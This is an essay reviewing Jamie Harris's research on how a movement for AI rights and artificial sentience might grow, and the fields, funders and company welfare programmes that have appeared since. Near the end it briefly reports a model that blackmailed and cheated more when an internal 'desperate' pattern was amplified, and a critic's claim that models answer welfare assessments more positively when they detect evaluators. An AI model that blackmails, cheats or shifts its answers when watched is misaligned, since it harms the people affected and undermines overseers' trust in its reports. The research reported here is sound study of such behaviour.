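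While the Commission was drafting its AI strategy, a law lecturer at the University of Artois organised an open letter against robot personhood, as the lecturer explains in SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018). The signatories included AI researchers, industry leaders and specialists in law and ethics. According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are. They rejected the assumption that humans could not be liable for what self-learning robots do, and called robot personhood legally and ethically "inappropriate", as RENFORCE Blog (2018) recounts.

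Agence Europe counted 162 signatories and reported a reply from Mady Delvaux, the member of Parliament responsible for the original report. She said Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the legal issues. The Commission's strategy did not mention robot personhood.

The episode supports Harris's fear of countermobilisation. Delvaux had to deny a proposal Parliament had never made, and one signatory, the director of the Campaign Against Sex Robots, opposed any moral consideration for artificial entities. But the idea came through a parliamentary committee, the kind of institutional route Harris favoured, rather than a mass campaign, and other professionals helped to defeat it. The Commission might also have dropped it without the letter. The case is better evidence for consulting the relevant experts before asking for a law than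 for avoiding the public.

Part of the problem may have been that Parliament started by asking for legal personhood, for reasons unrelated to cruelty. Harris cited a 2020 survey by Lima and colleagues in which people opposed most of 11 possible rights for future robots but supported protection from cruel treatment.

### The case for going public sooner

When Harris shared his lessons on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader from Animal Rebellion, an animal protest group, challenged his advice to bypass public opinion. The reader worried that advocates would win early technical fights but then struggle with larger moral ones, such as banning factory farming, because they lacked public support. As evidence that public opinion can be changed cheaply, the reader cited research suggesting that Extinction Rebellion had shifted it significantly for about £500,000.

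Harris guessed that the larger victories would still be possible, because public opinion often follows policy. He admitted that radical laws can provoke a backlash that an unprepared movement cannot withstand, and saw a case for starting with technical or lower-stakes issues. He had caveats about the Extinction Rebellion graph, but found the spike very impressive and shifted his view slightly, which seems about right. The group can't be credited with the whole spike, because Greta Thunberg's school strikes began in the same year as Extinction Rebellion. Climate campaigners could also point to decades of established science, and nobody has anything comparable for machine sentience.

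Less than two years later, Jacy Reese Anthis, who had edited Harris's *Key Lessons*, published an opinion piece called "We Need an AI Rights Movement" in The Hill, an American political newspaper. He wrote that AIs "are no longer mere tools like smartphones and electric cars". In an interview for AIM's *AI Sentience and the Moral Imperative*, he connected AI rights with the Sentience Institute's long-standing aim of expanding the moral circle. The institute mentioned the opinion piece while describing its team as almost exclusively focused on research rather than outreach.

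Harris had feared ridicule, and some followed. A writer at Daily Kos, an American political site, quoted the piece and could not tell whether it was "misguided or evil". One hostile post does not amount to a countermovement, and conditions had changed since 2021. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people were going to argue about machine minds whatever the researchers did.

By 2026 the argument had spread well beyond specialists. In June the Digital Minds Newsletter reported that Pope Leo XIV had denied in an encyclical that AI systems feel joy or pain. The biologist Richard Dawkins had told a chatbot that it was conscious. Advocates could no longer choose to keep public attention low, whatever the merits of doing so.

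Bales and Gabriel (2026), both of Google DeepMind, want to involve the public through discussion rather than a campaign. They argue that deliberation can produce an "overlapping consensus", in which people agree on policies for AI systems while still disagreeing about whether those systems are conscious. For instance, someone who thinks chatbots feel nothing and someone who fears they suffer might both oppose designing them to beg users not to leave. Where people can't agree on a policy, they may find compromises that give every side something. Bales and Gabriel concede that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and say it needs mutual respect and "democratic hope".

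This conflicts with Harris's interest in bypassing public opinion, though not with his warnings about one-sided persuasion. A rule that officials and experts agree on among themselves may pass sooner, but people who had no part in the decision have less reason to accept it when it becomes expensive.

Lucius Caviola, co-author of the 2025 survey of expert forecasts, expects severe disagreement. Many people will form strong attachments to AI companions and want to protect them. Companies will have trillions of dollars at stake in owning AI workers, and some safety activists may fear that giving AIs more freedom would endanger humans. He thinks a civil war over AI rights is very unlikely but sees disturbing parallels with the American Civil War, in which arguments about slavery were tied to wealth and political power. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* also predicts a period of confusion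 and deep disagreement, and notes that experts and the public are already divided.

If Caviola is right, waiting will not keep the subject out of politics. But he doesn't recommend a mass campaign, and he warns against politicising the issue. He wants experts and the public to agree in advance on which capacities would justify which rights, and he favours introducing protections gradually, since rights are easier to add than to take away. This is compatible with Harris's order of work, but it leaves much less time for the professional stage.

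### Corporate campaigns

In 2023 Harris recommended a more confrontational tactic, though for AI safety rather than artificial sentience. He wanted nonprofits with permanent staff to press AI companies for safeguards, starting with friendly meetings and moving on to bad publicity if the companies resisted. He saw a gap in the field between research groups such as GovAI and protest groups such as PauseAI. His model was animal advocacy, which had won about 3,000 new corporate policies in a decade. It had also found that 88% of the companies whose deadline for going cage-free had passed had kept their promise.

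In 2021, however, he had found that movements relying more on corporate campaigns and negotiations were less successful overall. The 2023 post does not mention this correlation, but cites cases from the same research in which pressure worked, such as the campaign that disrupted supplies of lethal injection drugs.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A campaign can change a company's behaviour without achieving the movement's wider aims, and movements may turn to companies because legislators have already refused them. Harris also advised farmed animal advocates in 2021 to diversify because they already relied heavily on corporate campaigns. AI safety had almost none, so the same advice would favour starting some. He still thought credible experts were the best place to begin. But he had used the correlation to argue against more corporate campaigning in 2021, and he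 should have told his 2023 readers about it.

A commenter who had worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, an animal charity, doubted that the same approach would work on AI companies. The commenter argued that companies usually give in when resisting costs more than complying, and that switching to cage-free eggs has a limited cost, whereas the losses from falling behind in AI could be almost unlimited. Harris replied that competition also gives campaigners leverage, because companies would fear even a few months' delay. The commenter then became less sure of the objection.

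The commenter also worried that campaigners did not yet have precise safety demands, and that companies readily make vague promises. Advocates for artificial sentience would have an even harder time, since in 2021 Harris was still asking whether they could usefully demand anything.

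## How did he think an academic field grows, and what has been built since?

Harris's plan depended on a research field that barely existed, so he needed some idea of how fields form. In 2021 he pointed to two young fields as models: welfare biology, the study of wild animals' wellbeing, and global priorities research, the study of how to do the most good with limited resources. In *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), he traced the origins of academic work on his own subject.

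He started from the 294 items in the literature review he had written with Anthis, then followed citations backwards through reference lists and forwards through Google Scholar. He set no strict rules for what to include and developed his categories as he read. To supplement his narrative, he searched the full text of the 270 items he could obtain for telling names and phrases.

| Search term | Items mentioning it, out of 270 |
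|---|---|
| Animals | 216 |
| "Science fiction" | 101 |
| Floridi | 80 |
| Gunkel | 73 |
| Bostrom | 71 |
| "European Parliament" | 30 |
| Solum (a law professor) | 27 |
| "Effective altruism" | 7 |

These counts are rough, because Harris didn't check each hit and several people can share a surname. Still, only seven items mention effective altruism, so the movement he worked in had little visible influence on the academic discussion, apart from Bostrom's writing.

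### Eleven streams that seldom met

Harris divided the history into 11 streams, including science fiction, animal ethics, robotics and social psychology. He found that researchers often seemed unaware of others working on the same question.

Four early writers on the legal status of AI, for example, did not cite one another. In 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig described a range of legal futures for AI, from property to a fully responsible legal entity. The attorney Marshal Willick considered "computer rights" in 1983, and the lawyer Robert Freitas wrote about robots' legal rights in 1985. In 1992 Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and whether it should have constitutional rights for its own sake. When Harris checked, Solum's article had 628 citations and Lehman-Wilzig's had 78, of which only seven were from before 2007. Harris suggested that Solum's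 post in legal academia and his choice of a mainstream law review may explain some of the difference.

Researchers also duplicated each other's ideas. Stanley Milgram had tested whether people would obey orders to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. In 2005 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a robot as the victim. Participants showed compassion for it but, when urged, carried on to the maximum voltage. A year later Mel Slater and colleagues did much the same with a virtual human, without citing Bartneck. Mark Coeckelbergh and Johnny Søraker, philosophers in the same department at the University of Twente, developed similar theories that base moral status on relationships, but did not cite each other.

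Some researchers left the subject out on purpose. The paper that launched "machine ethics" in 2004 defined the field as the study of how machines behave towards people and other machines, which excluded how people treat machines. Harris thought academic interest might have grown much earlier if people in neighbouring fields had been willing to take up such questions.

### Why did publications increase?

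The number of publications on AI rights seems to have grown exponentially since around the start of the century. Harris considered four explanations.

Pioneering authors may have inspired others or reassured them that the topic was respectable. This fits the timing, since several streams of research began between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, but it doesn't explain why the pioneers started.

Technological progress could be the common cause, which would explain why so many people had similar ideas independently. Authors often open by observing that robots and computers are becoming more capable and more common. But computing power had been growing exponentially for decades before the publications took off, and industrial robot installations grew only linearly in the 2010s.

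News events explain even less. The first one that several publications mention is from 2006, after the growth had begun, and a news story seems more likely to cause a brief spike than a lasting trend.

Finally, academic publishing has grown exponentially, so the topic may simply have grown with it. Harris took this explanation seriously but noted that individual subjects can depart from the general trend. Publications on AI, for instance, grew exponentially in the 2010s but not in the 2000s.

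He concluded that several causes probably worked together, which is plausible but hard to test with his data. Harris did not calculate AI rights papers as a share of all papers, which would help separate the field's growth from general academic growth. If, hypothetically, total academic output doubled while AI rights papers increased eightfold, general growth would account for one of the three doublings, and the other two would need a specific explanation. His collection may also exaggerate the growth, because search terms chosen in 2020 are better at finding recent papers than older ones that used different words.

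### Two routes to influence and four levers

Harris saw two ways authors had become influential. Bostrom, Solum and Slater wrote little on the moral consideration of artificial entities, but raised it within debates that already had a large audience. They also had strong credentials in those debates, which Harris thought might be necessary. David Gunkel and Luciano Floridi kept writing about the topic for years. Five of Floridi's main publications on information ethics had 2,037 citations between them by 2021, although they averaged only 15 a year in their first five years.

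Both routes are based on people who succeeded. Harris acknowledged that others had failed, and gave the example of Dennis Küster and Aleksandra Swiderska, whose four papers in the literature review had 10 citations in total. Citations also don't show that readers became more concerned about machines. Floridi himself wrote in 2017 that speculating about robots' rights was "distracting and irresponsible" when there were urgent problems of legal liability.

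From this history Harris derived four "levers" that might increase academic interest:

- imitating the publication strategies of the most successful authors
- engaging with neighbouring fields and debates
- creating specialised journals, conferences and research institutions
- doing more work on legal rights

The second and third levers depend on each other. Someone who wants an audience among lawyers or roboticists has to write about what interests those readers, and may gradually stop writing about artificial minds. Harris thought specialised institutions would help prevent this. In 2022 he found a "striking lack" of them, with few exceptions, such as a 2012 symposium on machines and moral responsibility.

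There is little evidence for the legal lever. The 33 papers that relied mainly on legal precedent had a median of 9 citations, compared with 4 for the whole collection. Six of them had at least 50 citations, compared with about four expected at the overall rate. Harris said that differences in citation habits between disciplines might explain the pattern.

He acknowledged that his research had limits. Authors may cite a paper that barely influenced them, to please a journal, or leave out one that influenced them, to seem original. He worked almost entirely from English sources and expected to have missed many Asian scholars. He warned against putting much weight on causal claims from a single historical case, and suggested interviewing researchers and comparing the field with others, such as AI alignment and cognitive science.

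### Publication and neighbouring fields since 2022

Researchers have since taken both routes to influence. The most prominent example of the first is *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including David Chalmers. They argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They recommended that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of either, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. This made moral status part of the debate companies were already having about how to develop AI responsibly.

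Others are building a specialist literature. Will and colleagues list two books on AI welfare published in the first half of 2026, one by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street and one by Soenke Ziesche. On the sceptical side, Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness belongs to living systems and that conscious AI is unlikely. Harris had noticed that earlier scholars mostly ignored the idea, but that explicit opposition became more common in the 2010s, so criticism from someone as eminent as Seth is another sign that the subject has become respectable.

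Consciousness science has moved closer to artificial sentience research than any other neighbouring field. On April 26, 2023, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science published an open letter calling for faster research on consciousness in response to progress in AI. The signatories, including the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted scientists to develop mathematical tools for modelling consciousness that could apply to artificial systems. They took no position on whether AI development should pause.

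Artificial sentience research now also draws recruits from AI safety. Fellowship programmes such as MATS and SPAR, which pair newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, support projects on digital minds. The founders of machine ethics, by contrast, had kept the subject out of their field.

### Institutions and money

Harris's third lever has seen the most obvious progress. The NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, which studies animals as well as AI, started in autumn 2022, a few months after his report. In May 2024 it secured a $6 million endowment, with $5 million from The Navigation Fund and $1 million from Polaris Ventures, and prepared to become a permanent centre. About 80 people attended its summit in April 2026.

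Long leads Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI sentience and welfare and planned its second annual conference for September 2026. Lucius Caviola launched Cambridge Digital Minds, which runs an online course and a residential fellowship and focuses on how society should respond. Cameron Berg founded Reciprocal Research to study AI consciousness experimentally. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* also describes a "project incubator" run by the nonprofit Sentient Futures. The incubator's first round brought together more than 120 mentors and mentees on 50 projects, several of them about AI. There are also signs of activity outside the English-speaking world, such as a conference on artificial consciousness in Shenzhen in March 2026.

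Specialised funding has followed. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, joined Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund in a "Digital Sentience Consortium". The consortium offered fellowships for researchers and people changing careers, and grants for applied projects. The Digital Minds Newsletter describes the consortium's call for applications as the first large one devoted to AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, Longview grantmaker zdgroff (2025) estimated that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time.

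Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* shows that the 2025 fellowships were mainly for computer scientists, neuroscientists and other technical researchers, with room for exceptional legal scholars and social scientists. In the 2026 round, which closed on July 24, Longview listed law, medicine and applied social science alongside the technical subjects. According to its *Request for Proposals*, Longview expected most project grants to start at between $50,000 and $2 million, and still considered the small number of people in the field the main bottleneck. Longview preferred open-minded inquiry to advocacy for a particular view, and was unlikely to fund philosophy of mind with no bearing on practical questions.

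Longview Philanthropy's emphasis changed between the rounds. In 2026 it wanted more work on what it would mean for an AI to experience something as good or bad, which researchers had neglected in favour of whether AI is conscious at all. This is closer to Harris's original concern, since a being that is conscious but indifferent to everything would not suffer.

But the money comes from few donors, and some have changed their minds. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, announced that it was leaving several areas and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. It declined to fund work on digital minds, which staff at its partner, Open Philanthropy, had been interested in exploring. By late 2025 Good Ventures appeared willing to consider such grants again.

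The Navigation Fund has handed its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, a science funder. In February 2026, McCaleb and Chou (2026) announced in *Program Update* that Astera would concentrate on intelligence and AI-enabled life sciences, but they did not mention digital sentience. Astera may keep some interest in the subject, since it plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on studying how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour. Longview's 2026 call names neither of its original partners, though they may still be giving. According to a Longview notice reproduced by Granted AI, a grants directory, about $2.5 million of vetted projects from the consortium still had no funding. Harris's third lever therefore depends on a handful of donors, and the NYU endowment is unusual in offering long-term security.

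### Legal work

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* is one of the most developed legal proposals. They argue that humans and powerful AIs with conflicting goals could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to attack first. If AIs had rights to own property and make enforceable contracts, both sides could gain from trade and would have a reason to keep the peace. The argument works even if the AI feels nothing. It fits Harris's advice to connect AI rights to human concerns, but it would not protect a suffering program that had nothing to trade and no power to threaten anyone.

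Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have since proposed an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal structure for identifying which AI agent caused a harm and holding it accountable. NYU's centre has started projects on legal personhood and economic rights for digital minds.

Harris recommended legal work because it gets attention, but legal proposals have also attracted opponents, as the European Parliament's "electronic persons" proposal did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood at the 2026 Davos meeting. A coalition of trade unions, religious groups and AI researchers made "No AI Personhood" one of its demands.

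### The companies

None of the four levers involves AI companies, which are now among the main places where the work happens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* and hired one of its co-authors, Kyle Fish, as an AI welfare researcher. It also commissioned an outside welfare assessment from Eleos and introduced a "bail button" that lets a model leave a distressing conversation. Google DeepMind has also hired people to work on digital minds, and in 2025 Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness, three years after the company fired Blake Lemoine.

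Companies own the most capable models, can examine them from the inside, and decide how to train them. Harris's history could not have revealed this advantage, because the researchers he studied mostly wrote about machines that didn't exist. Will and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers found 171 internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and affect what the model does. The researchers don't claim that Claude feels anything, but they found that it blackmailed and cheated on tasks more when they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, and less when they strengthened "calm".

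Anthropic also publishes welfare assessments with its new models. The assessment of Claude Mythos, in which Eleos and a clinical psychiatrist took part, concluded that it was the "most psychologically settled" model the company had trained. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that later models seem to have learned how to answer welfare questions. He points out that internal measures of emotion in the assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became markedly more positive once the model detected that the welfare team was asking. If he is right, reassuring results may reflect a model's training more than its welfare.

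A company that sells a system also has an interest in concluding that the system is content, and its promises are voluntary. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, and it could abandon its welfare commitments in the same way. The outside funding is not fully independent of Anthropic either. The EA Forum's page on Macroscopic Ventures lists investments in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds and a grant to the NYU programme.

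### How much of this is due to Harris?

Some direct evidence shows that people have used Harris's work. The careers charity 80,000 Hours recommends his 2021 post on artificial sentience, and later papers cite his research. Justin Bullock and colleagues used the AIMS survey, whose first wave Harris helped to design, to study what Americans think about regulating AI. Harris also publicised the 2023 open letter on the EA Forum, where he said he had no affiliation with the scientists who wrote it.

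Harris worked as a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures, one of the consortium's three founding funders, but nothing in the consortium's announcement links him to it. Longview's preference for research and field-building over advocacy closely resembles his advice from 2021. The things it funds, such as conferences, mentoring and new institutions, also closely resemble his advice, but anyone trying to build a field would probably choose these.

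Harris's historical research is a good reason not to read much into the resemblance. He found that lawyers, philosophers and experimenters had repeatedly arrived at similar ideas without any sign that they had read each other. He also warned that a missing citation doesn't rule out influence, and recommended asking the people involved.
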